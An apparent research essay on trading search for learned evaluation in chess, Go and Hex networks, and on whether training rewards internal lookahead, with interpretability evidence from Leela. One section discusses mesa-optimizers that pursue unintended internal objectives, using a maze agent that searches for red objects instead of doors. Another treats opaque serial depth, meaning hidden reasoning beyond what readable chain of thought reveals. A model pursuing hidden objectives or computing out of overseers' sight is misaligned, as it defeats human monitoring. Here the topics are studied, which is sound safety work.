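The copy is far from perfect. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built this way in 2017, was much weaker when it used only its network, without search, a difference that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) calls stark.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) measured the difference for chess in a tournament with 400 games per pair of players. The players also included the paper's own network, a DeepMind transformer with 270 million weights, which reached an Elo rating of 2299. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) tested a newer Leela network in a similar tournament and fixed the DeepMind transformer's rating at 2299, so Elo ratings from the two tournaments are roughly comparable.

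| Network | Plays the most probable move | Plays the move with the best value | With 400 MCTS simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, convolutional network (tested 2024) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind transformer (2024) | – | 2299 | – |
| Leela, transformer (2026) | 2374 | 2466 | – |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the middle column is a one-ply search, because the program evaluates the position after every legal move. Searching one ply adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for the older Leela network. The full search adds 693 and 566 points, respectively, to the policy networks.

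Leela's 2026 network, choosing moves by value, plays about as well as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. If the comparison between two tournaments holds, better training and network design have replaced a search of that size. But search still helps, since the older Leela network with 400 simulations is about 390 points ahead.

The DeepMind transformer learned to predict 15.3 billion move values from the chess engine Stockfish 16, rather than learning from self-play. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds to produce each value. The transformer was rated 412 points below Stockfish given the same search time. Its rating on Lichess was 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but 2299 against bots. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the label "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings are well above those from face-to-face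 play and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

Miłosz and colleagues also measured how well the 2026 Leela network finds forced checkmates without search. At every turn, the network had to choose a move that kept the forced mate.

| Forced mate in | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

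A mate in five takes nine plies, so an exhaustive nine-ply search would find every mate in five. The network replaces short searches almost completely but longer ones only partly.

One reason for the gap could be that the network learns the wrong task. It predicts how often a search would visit each move, and the most visited move isn't always the best one for a player that can't search on later turns. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this by training the network further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on mates in four rose to 81%, but the best version gained only 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8. The mismatch therefore seems to explain little of the gap, although longer training might have gained more.

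Braun's network shows how the benefit of search changes with its size. The network's ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 with fixed search limits, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Searches per move | None | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,658 | 2,456 | 2,925 | 3,114 | 3,251 |

The first 100 searches bring half of the total gain. After that, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before: 469 points, then 189, then 137.

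### Exchanging training for search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The game suits scaling experiments because enlarging the board makes it harder. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, using a search of 64 nodes (positions in the tree) per move. An existing program plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could also measure how far the snapshots were from perfect play.

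Once networks played better than at random, the best result for a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase, until it approached perfect play. Jones compares this to a toy game in which players draw as many random numbers as they have compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. With ten times as many, the odds are ten to one, which is exactly 400 Elo points, so extra training in Hex helps somewhat more than extra draws do in the toy game. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the toy game's slope of 400 points per tenfold increase as a standard for judging language-model agents that spend more compute on a task.

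Jones then took finished snapshots for the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes. As search increased, strength rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. For any given strength, ten times as much training compute cut the search needed by a factor of about fifteen, down to a minimum of one node. If ten times the training compute adds 500 points, so does fifteen times the search, or about 425 points per tenfold increase in search.

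Training uses compute once, whereas search uses it at every move. At Jones's exchange rate, training ten times longer saves compute overall once the program's search, totaled across all its moves, would otherwise use about ten times as much compute as the original training. Jones was surprised that the rate was so close to even, since he had expected search to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position the network might meet.

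None of this gives a gain per ply, because trees of the same size can reach different depths. An empty 9×9 board offers 81 moves, so a 64-node search can't try them all. A 512-node search could cover all 81 moves and a small fraction of the 6,480 replies, or consider two moves in every position and reach eight plies. As the policy network improves, the search tends to concentrate on fewer moves, so the same number of nodes can reach further ahead. When a trained network gains from a larger tree, the benefit may come from greater depth, a wider choice of moves or more reliable averages.

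### Shallow search in training

DeepMind's MuZero lets researchers limit search depth separately. Like AlphaZero, it combines MCTS with self-training, but it learns how its environment works instead of using the rules. One part of the network turns observations into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Another predicts the next hidden state and reward for each possible action, and a third estimates the policy and value. MuZero searches entirely among these hidden states.

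Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied MuZero on eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, and three tasks with simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They limited the search tree to a depth of one, two, three or five steps, or set no limit, while keeping the number of simulations the same. In Go, each step is one move by one player.

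They then tested the trained policy network without search, so the experiment measures how much searching deeper during training improves what the network learns, not how much searching deeper helps when choosing a move.

Depth made little difference in most of the tasks, and training with a two-step search gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Reward still tended to rise with depth in four tasks, with rank correlations of 0.96 in Go, 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and 0.52 in Ms. Pacman. In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so deeper search during training made the policy worse. Hamrick and colleagues found no clear effect in the other three tasks. A rank correlation measures how consistently reward rises with depth, not how much it rises, so a two-step search can do well in Go even though deeper searches reliably do better.

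Shallow searches may be enough because their results can accumulate over training. Suppose a win is six plies away. A two-ply search that starts two plies before the win finds it, and the value network learns that the starting position is good. A later search that starts two plies earlier reaches that position and uses the learned value. After a third round, the network can recognise the win from six plies away, although no search has looked more than two plies ahead. MuZero's value targets also include rewards from actual play, which add information from beyond the search tree.

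Hamrick and colleagues also separated the uses of search. They set the score of an untrained network to 0% and that of full MuZero to 100%, and took the median over the tasks:

| How MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Not at all (one step only, for training targets) | 46.7% |
| For training targets | 68.5% |
| For choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both | 90.3% |
| For both, and for choosing actions after training | 100% |

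Search therefore improved learning much more than it improved the finished player's decisions. It produced better training targets and led the program into situations that were more useful to learn from.

But two tasks were exceptions to this median. Without search after training, MuZero kept only 56% of its score in Go and 33% in Acrobot. Its win rate against Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%. The trained network was thus a poor replacement for search in Go, the task in this study that most resembles chess and Hex.

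### When imagined steps go wrong

A chess program applies the exact rules, so every position in its search tree is a real possibility. MuZero predicts each later step from its own previous prediction, so any error carries over. If each imagined step had a 98% chance of being right, a five-step sequence would be entirely right about 90% of the time, but a 25-step sequence only about 60% of the time.

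Looking further ahead still has an advantage if states closer to the outcome are easier to evaluate. Combined with the model error that each step adds, this can produce a best planning horizon. Suppose the value estimate has an error of 10 points, which shrinks by 10% for every step the program looks ahead. The first imagined step adds 0.1 points of model error, the second 0.2, the third 0.3, and so on.

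| Steps ahead | Error in the value estimate | Accumulated model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |

The best horizon is five steps. Halving the model error would extend it to eight, and halving the error in the value estimate would shorten it to three. A program with a better evaluation function gains less from looking further ahead, so the same model error outweighs the benefit after fewer steps.

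Hamrick and colleagues measured a similar effect in Minipacman by testing trained agents on mazes they hadn't seen before. With the learned model, rewards rose very slightly up to 125 simulations per move and then dropped sharply. With the real game simulator, rewards began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the earlier drop to model errors that accumulate over longer imagined paths, and the later one to errors in the value and policy estimates, which remain even when every imagined step is correct.

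In the external search by Schultz and colleagues, the language model also has to work out the position after each move. The program discards a branch if the model's answer doesn't follow the required format, but it would still accept a wrong position in the right format. A network that looks ahead within a single forward pass has the same problem, since no rule program corrects the positions it represents.

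### Substitutes or complements?

Evaluation and search are substitutes if improving one reduces the gain from the other, and complements if it increases that gain. The Hex result shows that a program can reach the same strength with more training and less search, but this alone doesn't settle which they are. We would also see a constant exchange rate if each added its own fixed number of points. Ten times as much search would then help a well-trained network as much as a poorly trained one, until play was nearly perfect. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out a related pattern in AlphaZero's board game results, where additional search improved play at every stage of training.

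In chess, there are signs that search and a trained evaluation are substitutes. The full search added less to the older Leela network than to AlphaZero's weaker one. Similarly, the 2026 Leela network was 278 points stronger than an older convolutional network when both played without search, but only 105 to 112 points stronger when Monroe and colleagues used them in the full Leela engine. However, draws probably account for much of this drop. About half of the engine games were drawn, and the new network won roughly 80% of the rest, which would correspond to a lead of about 240 points if there were no draws.

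Braun compared a network with a smaller version that had one-thirteenth as many weights. The small network needed 850 searches per move to play as well as the large one did with 64, so the better evaluation replaced a roughly thirteenfold increase in search. In the time the large network took for 64 searches, the small one could run only 186, and it was then 166 points weaker.

In one of Braun's other comparisons, the large network's lead grew when both networks searched more, which suggests that its better policy made the search more productive. In another, the lead shrank from 417 to 378 points when both networks went from 10,000 to 100,000 searches, but that change is within the margin of error.

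The clearest evidence that search depends on a good evaluation comes from Hamrick and colleagues. They replaced MuZero's search with one that ignored the policy network, tried every action in turn and chose the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, comparing the values of all actions led to much worse choices than following the policy network without search. Hamrick and colleagues think the value estimates were unreliable after actions that the policy rarely chose, so a search that tried them all was likely to pick one whose value was greatly overestimated.

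Search and evaluation are therefore complements during training, when search gives the network better targets and the improved network guides the next search. They are also complements when the evaluation is too unreliable for search to use. The chess results suggest that they become partial substitutes once a network evaluates positions well, though no experiment here varied both widely enough to show where the change occurs.

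## Does gradient training reward each small increase in internal lookahead?

An extra step of lookahead inside a network has to form through many small changes to the weights, and these changes have to lower the loss along the way. The argument that training steadily rewards deeper lookahead therefore needs four premises:

1. One more step of lookahead lowers the training loss.
2. A partly built step already lowers it a little.
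3. The gain exceeds what the same capacity would earn as better pattern recognition.
4. The architecture has room for another successive step.

If all four conditions hold at every depth, training should keep extending the network's lookahead until the network runs out of layers. If one fails at some depth, lookahead will probably stop growing there, even if looking further ahead would lead to better moves.

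Experiments on the benefit of deeper search are relevant only to the first and third premises. They show how much a complete extra ply improves decisions, and so how large a gain pattern recognition has to match. But the programs in those experiments ran search code that was already complete, so the results can't show whether half a step of lookahead improves decisions at all, or whether a network has spare layers.

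Even for the first premise, the results apply only loosely, because the loss depends on the training targets. A network that learns to predict beginners' moves may not lower its loss by spotting a tactic that beginners miss. Extra lookahead also doesn't affect the loss when it leaves the network's output unchanged. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of human planning built on the same idea. In the model, a person looks ahead a few steps and then relies on habit to judge what follows. Another step is worthwhile only if it could change the decision, and its value depends on how much better the new decision would be. The model also reproduces the gradual shift from planning to habit as people practise a task, which illustrates how pattern recognition can replace lookahead.

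### Three ways the loss could change

Suppose a network starts with no lookahead, and let its loss be the percentage of training positions in which it picks the wrong move. The table shows three invented examples of how the loss could change as the network looks further ahead.

| Steps of lookahead | Steady | Plateau | Valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 24% | 30% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 35% |
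| 3 | 17% | 10% | 12% |

On the steady schedule, each added step of lookahead lowers the loss, so gradient descent can move from each depth to the next, although the gains shrink from six points to three. On the plateau, the first two steps don't change the loss, so the gradient provides no direction for changing the weights. In the valley, starting to look ahead causes the network to make more mistakes, so training pushes it back towards no lookahead.

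Going from no lookahead to three steps removes 20 percentage points of error on the plateau schedule, 18 on the valley schedule, and 13 on the steady schedule. Comparing only the finished programs would be misleading, because the gain is largest on the schedules where gradient descent is least likely to find it.

A valley is more likely to come from competition for capacity than from lookahead itself making decisions worse. If weights that helped to recognise patterns begin to represent future moves instead, the network gets worse at recognising patterns before it gets better at looking ahead. A larger network with spare capacity can learn to look ahead while still recognising patterns as well as before, so its training loss need not rise. Looking a little way ahead can also worsen decisions directly, as minimax does in Pearl's board-splitting game, but a network can learn to give unreliable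 distant estimates little weight, which would turn that kind of valley into a plateau.

Noise can also help, because each update uses a random sample of positions. The weights may drift by chance along a flat stretch until they reach a slope, or across a small rise. A rise from 30% to 35% over two whole steps is much harder to cross, because nearly every update pushes the weights back.

The steady schedule doesn't guarantee a reward for each small increase in lookahead either, because the table covers only whole steps. The loss could stay flat for most of the way from one step to two, then drop at the end.

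### Why half a step may be worth nothing

To look one step ahead, a network has to represent a future move, compute what that move would change, and use the result to choose its current move. If any of these parts is missing, the other two don't improve the choice.

Training can be much slower when a step of lookahead needs several parts to work together. Suppose each part has a strength between 0 and 1, and the benefit of the step is the product of these strengths. The gradient for each part is then the product of the other parts' strengths. If three parts start at 0.01, each has a gradient of only 0.0001, whereas a part that was useful by itself would have a gradient of 1. If all the parts start at 0.01 and grow together under gradient descent, two parts take about 5 times as long as a single part to reach full strength, three take about 100 times as long, and four about 5,000 times.

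Parts that the network builds for other uses can therefore greatly shorten the time needed to develop the rest. If one of the three parts is already at full strength, the time needed for the other two falls from 100 units to about 5. Chess networks seem likely to have such parts. To judge the present position, a network needs to know which squares a bishop attacks, and the same information shows what the bishop could capture next.

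Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied this problem formally. In one of their examples, a network receives d inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to learn a function that depends on only four of them. One version of the function is

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄,

and the other is the last term alone. The network doesn't know which four inputs matter. With the full sum, it can discover z₁ first, which makes z₂ easier to find, and so on. With the last term alone, even three of the four inputs reveal nothing about the answer, so the network has to find all four together.

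Abbe and colleagues define the leap as the largest number of new inputs that the network must find at once. They conjecture that, with d inputs, learning takes about d training steps for a leap of one or two, and d^(k−1) for a larger leap of k. For 100 inputs, this means roughly 100 steps for the sum and a million for the single term, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. They proved a version of this for a class of functions, using two-layer networks and a modified form of training. In a simulation with ordinary training, the error dropped suddenly between long plateaus.

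Lookahead in a deep network isn't a product of a few inputs, so these numbers don't apply to it. But the result shows that a plateau needn't be permanent, and training may get past it if it runs long enough.

### Easy cases as stepping stones

Real training data contains both easy and hard cases. A chess network sees some positions that a single move decides and others that need a long calculation. Training on the easy positions can reward the first step of lookahead before the network can look two steps ahead.

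Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved that such a mixture can determine whether learning succeeds. Their task is a chain of lookups, such as working out what day John plays if he plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday. The prompt supplies those two links, but the model must already have learned that a quarterback plays football. In the mathematical version, the chain alternates between k links given in the prompt and k hidden links that the network must learn.

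If the training data contains only chains of the full length k, a broad class of learning methods that serves as a model of gradient descent needs either data or computation that grows exponentially with k. If the data also contains chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, a transformer can learn the task with an amount of data that grows only as a power of k. In the proof, until a layer has learned its part, its output carries no information and the layers after it receive a gradient of zero. The short chains train the first layer, and the next layer can then learn from its output.

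Wang and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with a standard transformer and chains of length four. The transformer learned the task when trained on 100,000 examples of lengths one, two and four, but failed when trained only on chains of length four.

A similar experiment with sentences gave a less encouraging result. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 500 people connected by 20 relations and trained a small language model on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The model then had to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in a single forward pass. The table shows how many training questions of the target length the model needed to reach at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

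| Relations to follow | Target length only | Shorter questions first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last column leaves out the shorter questions, a fixed set that the model saw in earlier stages. Yao and colleagues also tried mixing these questions into training from the beginning, but this helped only a little, and the model still needed two million questions with four relations.

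This result conflicts with the finding that a simple mixture of easy and hard cases is enough, but the two tasks differ. Wang and colleagues put half of each chain in the prompt, and their theorem uses a simplified network with a separate output for each chain length. The language model in the other study had to memorise every fact and use the same output for all chain lengths. Easy cases help in both studies, but presenting them first may matter more in realistic training. AlphaZero-style training partly follows this order, because the search that supplies the targets gets stronger as the network improves.

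Yao and colleagues also found that the need for training data comes mostly from the number of possible combinations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, 20,000 questions were enough for chains of four. If lookahead behaves similarly, training should extend it sooner along forced lines, such as a series of checks, than in positions with many reasonable replies. However, following a chain is easier than choosing a move, which also requires considering an opponent and comparing alternatives.

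### How far could the incentive reach?

Training on a mixture of easy and hard cases rewards each added step of lookahead, but the reward for later steps may be very small. Suppose half of the training cases need exactly one step of lookahead, a quarter need exactly two, and in general a share of 2^−k need exactly k. A network that already looks k − 1 steps ahead can then improve in only that share of cases by adding another step, so the incentive halves with each step.

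Suppose that training registers only gains above some minimum. If the minimum is 1 case in 1,000, the network stops at nine steps, because the ninth helps in 1 case in 512 and the tenth in 1 in 1,024. If the minimum is 1 case in 10,000, the network stops at 13 steps. Each tenfold increase in sensitivity adds only three or four steps.

Gradient descent has no such sharp cutoff, but limited data can have a similar effect. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks acquire skills in discrete units, starting with those they use most often. They assume that a network learns a skill once the data contains a certain number of examples that need it. If learning a step of lookahead takes 1,000 such examples, a million training cases are enough to learn any step needed in at least 1 case in 1,000.

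In their model, the usefulness of skills falls off as a power law, which is much slower than halving. The next table compares halving with a power law in which the share of cases is proportional to 1/k².

| Smallest gain that training registers | Steps if the share halves each time | Steps if the share falls as 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 77 |

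At the coarsest level, the two assumptions predict nearly the same depth, so early results could hardly distinguish them. But their predictions for longer training are very different. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence that the skills of language models follow a power law. Nobody has shown that steps of lookahead do too, and unlike separate skills, each step depends on the one before.

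Both columns assume that every step needs the same number of examples. In the question-answering experiment, when training did not start with shorter questions, each step needed ten times as many examples as the last. If that holds here and each step also matters half as often as the last, the training set must grow twentyfold for each additional step, so ten times as much data would not be enough to add one.

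According to Michaud and colleagues, the time needed to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to how often it is useful, which would make each step of lookahead take twice as long to learn as the previous one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this with a "Domino" model, in which the loss falls at the same rate with more training steps as with more parameters, implying that each new skill takes about as long to learn as the last. The Domino model fits published scaling results somewhat better, though the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes them. If lookahead followed this pattern, deeper steps would be learned with much less delay, even though they are rarely useful.

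### Does training favour search over good heuristics?

A network could satisfy the first two premises and still not learn to look ahead if other uses of the same weights lowered the loss more. The best-known debate on this question is about internal search, in which a network compares several candidate futures.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches for outputs or plans that score well by some objective represented inside it. Good results aren't enough without this internal search. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A chess network that only follows one likely line of play isn't a mesa-optimizer either.

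The concept matters for safety because training doesn't set the internal objective directly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to search for red objects instead, and the difference shows only when it meets a blue door.

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect such models. One is that search generalises to new situations. A fixed rule has to work across everything the network might encounter, whereas a search has to find a good action only for the case at hand. They express this in a toy model, in which training chooses x to maximise

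(P − f(x))/N + x.

P is the total effort available in training, and N is the number of kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The network itself does an amount x of optimization each time it runs, and building that ability takes f(x) of the training effort. The remaining effort is divided among ready-made rules for the N situations.

More internal search is worthwhile as long as one extra unit of x takes fewer than N units of training effort. Suppose it takes 50. With 10 kinds of situation, the same effort spent on rules would give each kind five units, compared with one from search, so rules are better. With 1,000 kinds, it would give each only 0.05, so search is better. The formula is thus a version of the third premise. But it assumes that training can go straight to the best value of x, so it doesn't address whether a partial search is useful. Hubinger and colleagues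 discuss that question separately as "reachability", and point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves.

Their other reason is compression. Listing every turn in the route through a long maze takes a lot of space, but a short program can find a route through any maze. If training is biased toward simple solutions, it might produce the search program even when there is only one maze to solve.

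Ivan Vendrov objected to the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) because short programs are often extremely slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, may be the shortest sorting program. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, but a neural network has fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 successive steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Computation used to compare candidates can't be used to improve a direct policy, so he expects training to produce something closer to a bundle of heuristics.

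He allowed for exceptions, such as randomised mazes. These may have few patterns to exploit, so search would need few resources compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could be enough to favour it.

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* that critics had too crude an idea of search. A person planning a trip to the shops looks for a free hour in the calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing and scoring every possible trip. Wentworth defines search as a process that takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for it. Such a process can first solve an easier version of the problem, ignoring some constraints, and use the answer to guide its work on the full problem. It can also call itself to solve smaller problems, which makes one general procedure more compact than many special ones.

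Vendrov replied in the comments that Wentworth's post had led him to think efficient forms of search were substantially more likely in trained networks. But he argued that a procedure that calls itself has an advantage only in recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so it would have to store several copies of the procedure.

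Wentworth and Vendrov continued to disagree about compression. Wentworth argued that a solution that needs fewer weights leaves the other weights free to vary, so training is more likely to find it. Vendrov answered that training often penalises large weights, which isn't the same as preferring short programs. He added that if networks were effectively short programs, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but people had managed a factor of about 2. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, considered a factor of two already substantial and thought the two kinds of simplicity might turn out to be roughly equivalent.

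Vendrov's budget argument is more relevant to a transformer, but it works only if the same computation could produce a better direct policy, which depends on the game. In Braun's chess experiments, a large network beat a smaller one that used the same time to run more searches. This supports using extra computation for evaluation once a program already searches. But the first searches brought the largest gains, so the first few steps of lookahead may compete much better than later ones.

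The need to handle new situations may also favour search. Thane Ruthenis made this point in the comments on Wentworth's post, arguing that an agent often faces problems it couldn't have memorised and that developers rarely repeat training examples. In chess, most middlegame positions are new, so a network has to generalise, but it could do so without search by learning patterns that apply to many positions.

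Part of the disagreement is about definitions. One commenter on Vendrov's post asked why search had to be all or nothing, and expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to guide a more efficient search. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, and said a program is more search-like the more it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences. He doubted that AlphaZero's policy network searches at all, while another commenter called it the clearest example of search among current systems. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

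If search is a matter of degree, it is more plausible that training rewards a partly built search. A network that checks one obvious reply in a few types of position is slightly search-like, and it may play slightly better than one that checks none. Training could extend these checks to more positions and more replies without first building a complete search algorithm. It might also stop at a set of special cases that never combine into a general search.

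### What another step costs inside a network

In a typical chess program, searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by about six. In a neural network, following a single line one move further takes more layers in sequence. Comparing several lines side by side takes wider layers, with more numbers in each to hold the different positions.

Suppose a 15-layer network needs three layers to read the position and output a move, and two more for every ply it looks ahead. It can then search six plies along one line. If it considers two moves at each ply, it must represent 64 final positions, or 729 with three moves. The number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of plies, but the width needed for a full tree grows exponentially. An exhaustive search of all legal moves is infeasible, so any internal search in chess has to be very selective.

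The network runs every layer whether or not it looks ahead, so lookahead only displaces other computation those layers could have done. Spare capacity helps because layers that contribute little can be used for lookahead with little loss.

Experiments with chains of facts suggest roughly how many layers a step takes. When Yao and colleagues altered the information about the first person in a four-step chain, the effect on the answer was strongest in the first layer. The effect was mainly in the second and third layers for the second person, and in later layers for later people, so the model was looking up one link after another.

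They also proved that a transformer following k links needs at least k/(8pdH) layers in the worst case, where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of attention heads (the units that move information between positions in the text). The theorem assumes that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on the person in the question. For a model the size of theirs, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound for four links is far below one layer and doesn't explain why the trained model took several. The bound shows that width can substitute for depth in principle, but the trained model worked through the links in sequence.

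A network can follow some chains with far fewer layers than links. In the construction by Wang and colleagues, the first layer works out one pair of lookups from every possible starting point. The second layer joins neighbouring pairs, the third joins the results, and the length doubles each time, so five layers are enough for k = 16. The network has to compute what follows from every starting point at once, which is feasible for a small maze, where the starting points are squares, but a chess network couldn't do this for every possible position.

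*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a language model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without a readable intermediate step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Redwood Research, 2026) applies a related measure to models with public weights. Depth by this measure closely tracks the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years.

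A different architecture could change that quickly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a block of text over repeated passes instead of writing one token at a time. The upper limit on its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard model if people can't interpret what it carries from one pass to the next, and 1.1 times if they can. These are limits on how long a hidden computation could be, and a model may use much less of that length for looking ahead.

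### Which premises are secure?

In chess, each of the first several steps of lookahead probably lowers the loss, as long as the training targets come from strong play. This is less certain in games where an extra ply adds little, or where most training positions don't depend on it. A network with a dozen or more layers has room to compute short lines, but probably not long lines or broad searches.

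It is much less certain whether a partly built step helps. Researchers could test this by saving copies of a network throughout training and locating the weights that contribute to one step of lookahead. They could then reduce the effect of those weights to 75%, 50% and 25% of normal. If the loss rises gradually, part of a step is useful, but if it jumps as soon as the effect weakens and then stays flat, the step works only as a whole. The test should include copies from before the step was complete, because the rest of a finished network may have come to depend on the complete step. Researchers could also remove the easiest positions from the training data and see whether longer lookahead still develops.

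It is also unknown whether lookahead reduces the loss more than pattern recognition would with the same capacity. Researchers could test this by disabling lookahead in a trained network, keeping it disabled, and continuing to train the rest. If the loss returned to its previous level, pattern recognition alone could have made equally good use of that capacity. The comparison should cover several games and use networks of the same size. If the benefit of deeper external search indicates how strongly training favors internal lookahead, the networks should recover least in the games where an extra ply of external search helps most.

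## What lookahead have researchers found inside trained networks?

To disable a network's lookahead, researchers first have to find it in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

### What counts as evidence

A strong case for internal search needs three findings:

1. Researchers can read a future move from the activations while the network is choosing its present move.
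2. Changing the representation of that future move changes the present move.
3. The network represents several candidate futures, and making one look worse shifts its choice towards another.

The first two are enough to show internal lookahead.

Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict a future move from a network's activations. An accurate probe can mislead in two ways. It may have learned to work out the move itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on a random network or on the raw input. The activations may also contain information that the network never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

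Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two similar inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes, the output depends on something stored in those activations, but patching alone doesn't show what it is. In chess, for example, a square that matters for a future move may also matter to a rule about weak squares.

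Patching can also miss real effects. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the output of one attention head at a time in a language model and saw no effect, but replacing five together changed the result substantially. They also warn that a patched representation may influence the output only because someone inserted it. The evidence for lookahead is therefore much stronger when probes and interventions locate it in the same part of the network.

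### Chess: a few plies along forcing lines

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied suits these methods because it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three plies. They removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500.

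This selection favours positions where lookahead is likely, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. It also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook checkmates on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a copy of each position with a slight alteration, chosen to strongly change Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

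Jenner and colleagues found that patching the third ply's target square in layer 10 would, on average, cut the probability of the correct move from, for example, 50% to 13%. They also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any square other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third plies. On average, that effect would cut the probability from 50% to only 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often moves this information from the third ply's square to the first ply's square. The head uses 4,096 numbers to set how much information each square draws from every other. Setting just the number for those two squares to zero could cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over 10% of puzzles. Setting all the other numbers to zero has a much smaller effect.

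Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from carrying information away from the third ply's square, the correct move lost at least as much probability in 60% of the longer puzzles. Leela therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do from its new square.

A probe given the first ply's target square identified the third ply's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a random network. The probe and the interventions identified the same squares, which makes a coincidence unlikely. But all of this evidence concerns a single line of play.

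Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. Patching the fifth ply's square affected the first move in most types of five-ply puzzle. Probes found the seventh ply's square more often in Leela than in a random network, but their accuracy was low. Cruz places the limit of Leela's lookahead at about seven plies.

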